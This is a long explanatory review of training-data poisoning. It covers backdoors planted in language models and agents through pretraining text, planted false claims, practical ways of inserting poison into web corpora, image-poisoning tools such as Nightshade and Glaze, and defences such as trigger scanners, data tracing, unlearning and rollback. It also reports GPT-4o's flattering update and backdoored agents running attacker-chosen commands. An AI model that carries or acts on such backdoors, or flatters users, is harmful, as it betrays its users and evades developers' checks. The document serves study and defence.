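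A backdoor with a rare trigger changes the model's behavior in situations that hardly ever arise. To lower general ability, poisoned text has to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, where it competes with everything else in the corpus. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't show how much material a campaign such as Poison Fountain, which aims for general decline, would need.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general decline directly. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

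Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In a standard smooth model, a would be 2, so half as much poison would do a quarter of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples in the data are the reason.

They deliberately used larger shares of poison than researchers who study backdoors. An invented example shows why. Suppose corrupting 10% of a corpus raises perplexity by 20%. If a is 1, a share of 0.00016% raises it by 0.00032%. If a is only 0.5, which makes small shares much more harmful, the rise is still just 0.08%. Nobody has tested the formula at such tiny shares, but an effect of this size would be hard to tell apart from the normal variation between training runs.

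### False claims that need no trigger

An attacker who plants a false claim, unlike one who plants a backdoor, can reach anyone who asks about the subject.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted answers to 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then fine-tuned them into chatbots with clean data. The models became more likely to favor the planted answers, even when the questions were worded differently from those in the poison. One model stated that California was larger than Texas and gave false areas for both.

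These results needed much more text than a gibberish backdoor does. A 0.1% share was 100 million tokens. If the researchers divided it evenly, each of the 100 comparisons received about a million tokens, more than twice the total in the 250-document attack. The comparisons were also narrow. Many pages give the length of the Nile, but far fewer compare it with the Yangtze, so the planted text competed with less other text than a claim about a capital city would.

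False medical claims could do more harm. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that contained 0.001% medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

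The effect was small compared with that of a trigger, which can make a model fail almost every time. A small effect would be expected if the false claims had to compete with a lot of accurate medical text, so the poisoned share of the training data probably matters here. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, over 350 times as much as in the 250-document attack. A program could easily generate that much text, though it would be a lot for one person to write.

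Alber and colleagues also built a defence that works without anyone having to find the poisoned documents. It checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.7%, so about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless.

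### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining. Models go through further training before the public uses them, and this may remove the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues had already tested this with four kinds of attack, including the false comparisons. They fine-tuned each poisoned model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

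- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without it, the output was indistinguishable from a clean model's.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat text from its own input, which could reveal a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more than a handwritten request did.
- The false comparisons still biased the model's answers.

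The fourth attack was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suggest the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

Safety training also works directly against this last attack, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it contains nothing about a phrase that leads to gibberish. The later experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. The German backdoor faded slowly when they continued to train Pythia on ordinary clean text, and almost disappeared when they fine-tuned the model to answer in English even when asked in German. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%.

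Enough ordinary training can have the same effect, at least in fine-tuning. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless examples. After about 100,000 of these, the backdoor hardly worked. But Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that some backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. They had inserted those backdoors through fine-tuning, which outsiders normally can't access.

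### A more dangerous behaviour

Some models, called agents, can run commands on a computer, so poisoning them could do serious damage, whereas a model that writes gibberish is only a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a command chosen by an attacker.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. All later training used clean data and followed a realistic sequence, including practice on computer tasks that a program could check. They then gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the harmful command.

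With the more effective type of poison, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was harmless-looking text in the user's own request, but only 10.5% of the time when it was a rare string in material attached to an unrelated task. On prompts without a trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poison didn't make the models less capable. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

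These results required far more poisoned data than the 250-document attack. In a single run with the rare trigger, the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. These documents were much shorter than those in the earlier study, so they totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish. On 98.6% of the prompts, all 32 attempts failed.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | Result |
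|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 168,000 tokens (100 documents) | No backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 tokens (250 documents) | Worked at every size; measured before fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100,000 tokens | No clear effect after fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million tokens | Clear effect after fine-tuning |
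| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare trigger | About 500,000 tokens (2,500 documents) | Worked on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 100 million tokens | Worked on 10.5% of prompts on average, with 32 attempts at each |

Both studies of gibberish put the minimum between about 100,000 and a million tokens. The command backdoor seems to need hundreds of times more. The number of documents needed to poison a model therefore depends on the behaviour being planted, and the figure of 250 applies to one of the easiest.

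Larger models may be more vulnerable to this kind of attack. With the harmless-looking trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in leading models, but they haven't tested any model above 4 billion parameters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the opposite for poisoning that made models prefer one company over another. Before fine-tuning, models of different sizes were about equally biased. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. These models were smaller than most of those in the other experiments, and the attack used no trigger. Fine-tuning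 may correct a preference that shows up in ordinary answers more easily than a reaction to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Until someone tests both attacks on the same large models, we won't know which trend applies to the systems people use.

A company can also limit what a backdoored agent does, even if it doesn't know about the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, asking a person to confirm risky ones and giving the agent access only to what it needs. These precautions don't depend on recognising the trigger, so they can help even when it looks like ordinary text.

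### Getting the documents selected

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the web.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that poisoning a dataset could be cheap. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites' domain names expire, and whoever buys them controls what later developers download from those addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

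They found a similar weakness in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but it stays in any copy made before then. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so the attacker could have altered up to 0.27% of that data. Wikipedia's share varies a lot between corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open collection.

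Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture so that developers could detect any that had changed. Six of the datasets adopted this. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or waiting until editors had time to correct them.

Graf and colleagues examined a route that doesn't depend on a particular dataset, the public comments under web pages. They didn't post anything. Instead, they took real pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

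0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. A program could attempt that many, but the attacker would need more if moderators or spam filters removed some of the comments before a crawler arrived.

The comments were also much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens instead of 420,000. Graf and colleagues tested how such comments affect models, using a share of poison no smaller than 0.001%. For their largest model, that was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, placing that many would take nearly 8 million attempts.

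Anthropic thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting material selected for the training data rather than producing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the developer can inspect the data and the finished model. But a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would still let through 250 out of 25,000, so the developer has to catch nearly all of them.

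How well a developer can defend against poisoning depends partly on what the poison looks like. Many developers have a model rewrite text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison from documents meant to cause gibberish, the attack for which 250 documents had been enough, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language survived.

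## Whether altered images protect artists or damage image models

An artist can alter a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, yet a model mistakes it for something else. A false sentence in ordinary language, by contrast, misleads both people and models. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, alter pictures in this way.

An image generator converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features, which represent what the picture shows and in what style. Small, carefully chosen changes to many pixels can shift these features a long way. To use an example from the Glaze website, a realistic charcoal portrait can look to a model like a modern abstract painting. Nightshade can give a photograph of a dog the features of a cat. It looks for a change δ, too small for people to notice, that makes this distance as short as possible:

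D(F(x + δ), F(a))

Here x is the photograph of the dog, a is a picture of a cat, F converts pictures into features, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. The altered photograph is still correctly captioned "dog", so a model trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

### Protecting one artist or damaging a model

Artists alter their images with Glaze to counter style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a copy of an image model on a few of an artist's works and generates new pictures in the same style. *Glaze* (2023) explains that a model trained on altered works learns a distorted version of the style, so its imitations look recognisably different. This affects only the mimic's copy of the model. Mimics typically use only 10 to 20 pictures, so an artist who alters everything they publish controls nearly all of the mimic's training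 set.

Nightshade targets the base model, which a company trains on millions of pictures and offers to everyone. Any one artist's work is a tiny part of that data. Glaze is poorly suited to poisoning such a model. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that doing so with Glaze took about 800 pictures per subject, roughly as many as with ordinary pictures given the wrong captions.

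### What Nightshade did to four models

Shan and colleagues trained one image model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each. They attacked 121 subjects and styles, such as "dog", "car" and "cubism", and used an automatic classifier to count how often the model drew something else. The unpoisoned models did so less than 8% of the time.

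| Method | Models | Poisoned pictures per subject | Wrong subject drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions | Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Wrong captions | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Wrong captions | Three updated models | 750 | 85% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | All four | 200 | Over 84% |

Rewording the request did little to avoid the attack. With 100 altered pictures, the attack on Stable Diffusion XL succeeded 85% of the time for the subject itself and 76% for the most closely related subjects, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog". For unrelated subjects, the rate was 5%, no worse than for a clean model. The attack also worked at least 72% of the time when the researchers used one model to alter 200 pictures and trained a different model on them. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 500 pictures still drew the wrong subject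 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

### Why one subject takes so few pictures

Altered pictures of dogs compete mainly with clean pictures of dogs and similar animals, which are relatively few even in a huge collection. Shan and colleagues call this scarcity *concept sparsity*. In the million-picture training set, each subject had about 2,260 related clean pictures on average. Altered pictures also influence the model more than clean ones do, because they all push it towards the same wrong answer, while clean pictures vary a great deal.

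When the researchers added more clean pictures of a subject, the number of altered ones they needed rose in proportion, to about 2% of the clean pictures on average. The backdoor that took 250 documents in language models was different, because its trigger had no clean examples to compete with. The often-quoted figure of 100 pictures therefore doesn't apply to a model of any size. LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection, has 600 million pictures. If the 2% rule held at that scale, which the experiments did not test, a model trained on it from scratch would require these numbers:

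| Subject | Related clean pictures | Altered pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 390,000 |

Updates to existing models are an easier target. The three existing models had already learned each subject from nearly a million pictures on average, yet 100 altered ones were enough to override that training. About 0.1% of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic are labelled as dogs, so an update of 100,000 pictures with a similar mix would contain only about 100 clean ones with that label. Mixing older pictures into each update would probably make a model harder to attack.

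Damaging the whole model takes far more poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 subjects in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each. The model then did badly even on requests they had not targeted, such as "a person". Its score on a standard measure of distance from real pictures rose from 15.0 to 39.6, which is worse than a 2017 model (35.5) and not far from random noise (49.4).

But poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures, a fifth of everything in that update. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned subjects for similar damage, or 50,000 pictures added to a million. If the damage depends on the share of altered pictures, the same attack on a collection of 600 million would take about 30 million. The experiment shows that many artists acting together could in principle ruin a model, but not that they could realistically ruin a large company's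 model.

### Getting rid of the changes

In their own tests, Shan and colleagues found Nightshade hard to filter out. One filter flagged pictures that were unusually hard for a clean model to learn, and another flagged pictures that didn't seem to match their captions. Each caught 47% of the altered pictures but also discarded 10% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell by less than five percentage points.

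*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did much better. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so the researchers altered pictures of their own, compared them with the originals and trained a program to recognise the differences. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones in the test. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 100 altered pictures to go undetected would have to publish about 500,000.

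The program also estimates the change and subtracts it from the picture. Foerster and colleagues call this removal effective, but the 99.98% figure is only for detection. The difference between detection and removal matters to artists because a developer who can clean an altered picture can train on it instead of discarding it.

Removing Glaze is harder to score because people have to judge whether an imitation resembles an artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues imitated ten artists, using 18 pictures from each. They protected the pictures with Glaze or one of two similar tools, then tried four simple ways around the protection. Paid participants compared these imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, participants would prefer each kind half the time.

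The best method, which adds random noise to a picture and then rebuilds it with an AI upscaler, scored a median of over 40% against every tool. Even when no one tried to remove Glaze, the volunteers preferred the imitation of the protected work 30% of the time. Glaze's original evaluation had implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues had used a different, freely available fine-tuning program, which alone weakened the protection. The volunteers weren't artists, since most artists had been reluctant to take part, and artists might have noticed more differences.

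Later papers also describe weaknesses in image protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure that software can detect even when people can't see it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove such protections, and warns that this will get easier as the models improve. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), which deals with protection against AI editing, identifies a more basic weakness. The protector has to calculate the change for a particular model, but someone who wants to edit the picture can clean it first and then use a different model.

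### What the makers of the tools reply

The Glaze team confirmed that the upscaling method significantly affected the first version of the program and had some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in response. They pointed out that the method replaces much of the original picture with guesswork, so it destroys details of the style that the mimic wants to copy. This loss of detail protects textured work better than flat, smooth drawings. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) made similar criticisms of an earlier removal method, which showed several limitations in their tests.

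The Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues disagree mainly over whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tools will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Foerster gave a similar reason for publishing LightShed, saying in a University of Cambridge statement that artists need to know they are still at risk. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether the artist would have published the work anyway. Many artists have to publish online to find customers.

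Nightshade's stated aim is only to make unlicensed training more expensive. Ben Zhao, one of its makers, told a University of Chicago podcast that the aim was to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". Shan and colleagues argue that a company would have to run any detector of altered images on millions or billions of pictures, and that even a perfect detector would help artists by keeping their work out of training.

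It is less clear how much the tool adds to a company's costs. Shan and colleagues say that training the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor hours and cost $600,000. If a detector needed a hundredth of a second per picture, which is only a guess, checking 600 million pictures would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly 1% of the training time. Updating the detector for each new version of Nightshade would cost more, but the total would probably still be small for a large company. The tool also has drawbacks for artists. Altering one picture took an average of 94 seconds on a graphics card, and MediaNama (2024) reports that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

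### The argument from timing

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, had already argued that this kind of protection can't last. They studied Fawkes, an earlier program by some of the same Chicago researchers, and LowKey, a similar tool. People use these to alter photographs of themselves so that a facial recognition system that collects the photographs won't recognise their faces later.

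Users are at a disadvantage because they have to choose an alteration before publishing a photograph, while a company that copies the photograph can keep it and choose a training method later. The alteration therefore has to work against every method that anyone discovers while the photograph is still useful. The company needs only one method that works on the photographs it already has, and it can ignore newer photographs until it finds a way to deal with those too. Better alterations don't start an arms race, because users can't apply them to copies the company already has.

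Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested tools that alter photographs to protect people from facial recognition, using pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary recognition model misidentified 8% of unprotected users and between 55% and 77% of those whose photographs had been altered. After the researchers trained the model on altered and unaltered photographs of other people, the tools no longer protected users.

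A facial recognition company that had never heard of these tools could still overcome them by waiting for newer models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes caused errors 100% of the time in the model it targeted, but it failed against newer designs. LowKey remained effective for longer, but failed against a model adapted from OpenAI's CLIP, which was released in the same month as LowKey. Upgrading Fawkes did little for earlier users, because the targeted model made errors only 6% of the time when half of a person's photographs had the old protection and half had the new. A single unprotected photograph could also undo much of the protection, and most people already have some online.

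Much of this applies to Glaze, as its makers acknowledge on their website. An artist can alter a portfolio again with a newer version of Glaze, but old copies remain in other people's archives, and a recognisable style may stay valuable for a whole career. Art that was online before Glaze appeared in 2023 had no protection.

The argument is weaker against Nightshade, which only has to work once. A company training a model this year can't use a cleaning method discovered next year, and if it waits for one, it may fall behind competitors that are releasing new models. But it can train on older pictures in the meantime, and LightShed has already shortened the wait for a cleaning method.

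### Whether the argument applies to text

Removing Nightshade from a picture of a dog leaves a good picture of a dog with a correct caption. A false sentence can't be cleaned this way, because the poison is the statement itself. If a page states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, no program can find the error from the pattern of letters alone; it needs facts about the rivers. This is probably why most of the false claims in the experiment by Graf and colleagues survived automatic rewriting.

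False statements in text also stay effective longer than altered images. Nightshade exploits the way current models convert images into features, so a new model design can make it useless. Any language model that learns facts from text can learn false ones, so a new design doesn't solve the problem by itself.

The developer still has the advantage of moving second, because the text is fixed once it is archived and a later model may be able to detect that it contradicts other sources. Detection works best for subjects that many people write about. Hundreds of reliable accounts will probably contradict an invented detail about a recent election within a year, but a false founding date for a small village could go unchallenged until someone else writes about it.

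Text can also be protected by a technical trick, much as a picture can be altered. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface intended to pollute unauthorised AI training. A typeface can do this if the letters on the screen differ from the characters stored in the page, but a developer could recover the real text by taking a screenshot and running software that reads it.

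Writers can't protect their work as artists try to, because adding false facts to an essay makes it worse, while a glazed painting still looks like the original. As SoylentNews points out, people can poison text without any special tool, for example by making up websites or editing Wikipedia. But those falsehoods appear outside the writers' own work, and may mislead readers long before a developer collects them.

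## Whether the damage is noticed and can be undone

Poisoned training data does lasting harm only if the developer misses it or can't repair the model. A developer can compare a new model with the previous one, trace a fault to the data that caused it, and remove the fault with further training. If that fails, the developer can retrain from scratch or return to an older version.

### What ordinary tests show

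Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor on questions that neither model saw in training. This takes much less compute than training and easily detects a general decline. If a model answers 80% of 10,000 questions correctly, chance moves its score by about 0.4 percentage points, so a fall of two points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The loss of rare knowledge is harder to detect because it barely changes the overall score. A separate test of 1,000 questions about rare facts would reveal it immediately, but only if someone thinks to create one.

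An obvious fault can reach users if no test measures it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Nobody had attacked the model, and OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release because it appeared in ordinary conversations.

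A backdoor gives users no such warning, because it has no visible effect until someone enters the trigger. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens, and a developer who tested a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and they may reproduce pieces of them, including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. The scanner then ranks suspicious phrases, partly by whether they make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and produce unusually predictable output. The search is also easier because an inexact trigger can still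 set off the backdoor. In some models, a single token from the trigger is enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It also needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but ordinary chatbot customers do not.

Microsoft's scanner may do badly with less rigid triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step.

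### Tracing a fault to its source

After seeing a model misbehave, a developer needs to find the training examples responsible. One approach is to calculate each example's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the weights. If that change would make the bad behaviour more likely, the example may be partly responsible.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough to process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They gave the method examples of the harmful answers and measured how well its scores separated 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 similar secure ones. Guessing would rank the insecure program higher in 50% of random pairs of one insecure and one secure program. The method did so in 86.5% of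 pairs for one model but only 60.4% for the other.

The researchers also removed the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset that most resembled unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to one automated attack on their safety rules, and largely kept their abilities. But this discards almost 190,000 examples, most of which look harmless. Most of the researchers work for DatologyAI, a data-curation company.

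The study did not trace pretraining data. If each web page took as long to process as one of these examples, tracing a corpus of 15 billion pages would take about 128,000 processor hours, or a day on about 5,300 processors. A large company could afford that. Accuracy is the greater obstacle. Even if a method ranked a planted page above 99.9% of the clean ones, 15 million clean pages would still rank higher.

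Poisoned examples are much easier to find in small datasets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, and a method based on the model's internal representations found them with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients did poorly in the same test, so a developer can't rely on one technique for every case. The successful method also needed a prompt that triggered the backdoor, which a developer doesn't have before the first incident.

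Searching the corpus for the bad output may also find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training text. They added other text designed to have the same effect on the weights as training on the secret prompt and response. This text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and didn't lower the models' scores on standard tests. The technique was meant to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same idea.

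### Removing a backdoor without retraining

If developers know a backdoor's trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether this also removes backdoors that nobody has found. They planted up to eight kinds of backdoor in six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, then removed one at a time. Each removal took about 84 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Of the training samples, 1% contained the trigger followed by normal text.

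Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, removing a backdoor that made it switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. Training on the same amount of clean text without any triggers left the backdoors in place. But two backdoors that made models write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds, so an attacker who chose that kind of behaviour would be harder to stop.

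These results suggest an odd defence in which developers plant their own backdoor and then remove it, hoping that an unknown one will disappear too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour. When the researchers then removed the second backdoor, the first one's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

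The agent lost little of its ordinary ability, but its internal activity still showed signs that it recognised the old trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control what the model does next. A developer could therefore switch off a harmful action while leaving part of the mechanism behind it intact. Nobody has shown that any of this works on a leading model, and in both sets of experiments researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining, except for a few in Bouger and colleagues' work.

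*MUBox* (2025), an earlier study of image models, found that removal methods vary greatly in how well they undo poisoning, even when the developer already knows which pictures are poisoned. One method worked for 2,500 mislabelled pictures but lost accuracy when removing 5,000.

### Going back or starting again

The quickest remedy is to restore the previous model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on the Sunday after the faulty release, which quickly reduced the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours and required no retraining, but it also removed any improvements in the update.

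A rollback doesn't help if the older version has the same fault. A backdoor can go unnoticed for several releases, especially if each new model starts from the same pretrained base. The developer then has to train a new base. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

6 × parameters × tokens

Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion calculations per second would need about 4.4 million hours, which would cost almost $9 million at $2 an hour. Larger models cost much more, and the developer also loses weeks or months.

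Copies of the model saved during training can make the damage cheaper to undo. Souly and colleagues spread 250 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and no model learned the backdoor from 100. A developer who returned to a copy saved 40% of the way through, when the model had seen about 100 of the 250, could probably continue training on clean data and save 40% of the cost of a full training run.

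But retraining brings the trigger back if the developer has identified only some of the poison, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. A developer who finds half of 500 planted documents would still train on the other 250. Schoepf and Foster's method instead removes the trigger from the existing model, working from a partial list of poisoned examples. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

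An attacker can also try to slow the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes people who supply data to a company and later demand its deletion, as privacy law may allow. They design the data so that a quick deletion method becomes slow and saves much less computation than intended.

### Systems that keep learning from their users

All these remedies rely on a pause between training and release. There was almost no pause with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and intended to learn from the people who talked to it. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, and Tay was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day, which ended the attack, but the episode damaged the company's reputation. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated what users told it to say, so Tay is only partly an example of a model learning from bad data.

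Developers of today's chatbots use feedback from users only when they train a later version, so the loop is slower than Tay's and leaves time for tests. OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Some loops stay stable on their own. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when people post a model's answers online and its developer collects them for the next version. In each round, the dataset gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Suppose the model exaggerates any bias in its training data by at most δ. If the data are already biased by b, the model's labels are biased by at most b + δ. In the long run, the new examples are as biased as the old ones, so

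b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ), which gives b = kδ/m

The model adds another δ, and its own bias can therefore reach at most

(m + k)/m × δ

The final bias is at most twice the initial exaggeration if the model labels half the new examples, and at most five times if it labels 80%.

In their first test, half of all the pictures showed dogs, and the researchers retrained an image classifier for 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset was growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen only improvement.

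A model that began by greatly exaggerating an imbalance in its data did worse. In a set of photographs of people doing various activities, 70% showed women, but the first model labelled 90% as showing women. After 16 rounds in which 80% of the labels came from the model, that share was 97%.

For text, the way the model chose its words mattered most. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula had predicted.

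The formula assumes that the people in the loop are honest, but it can be extended to attackers who add j slanted examples to every round alongside m from honest people. If the model doesn't exaggerate the slant, the slant in the data eventually reaches j/(m + j) of the slant in the attackers' examples. Suppose each batch of 1,000 contains 800 labels from the model, 190 from honest people and 10 from attackers. The attackers supply 1% of the data but end up with 5% of the influence, because the model's labels repeat the mixture people give it. A persistent attacker therefore has an advantage in an automatic loop, although a developer who keeps a trusted test set can still notice the drift and stop the loop.

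### Small models and borrowed ones

A hospital or a small company may have only a few thousand examples to train on, so a few dozen bad ones matter more. It may also lack a separate set of clean data to test against. But a person can read a dataset that small in full, which is impossible with a web crawl.

Some repair methods need little clean data. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a clean sample less than 10% as large as the training set, then merges it with the damaged model to dilute the backdoor. For a dataset of 2,000 examples, someone would have to check fewer than 200 by hand. Checking is hardest in fields where only a few experts can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

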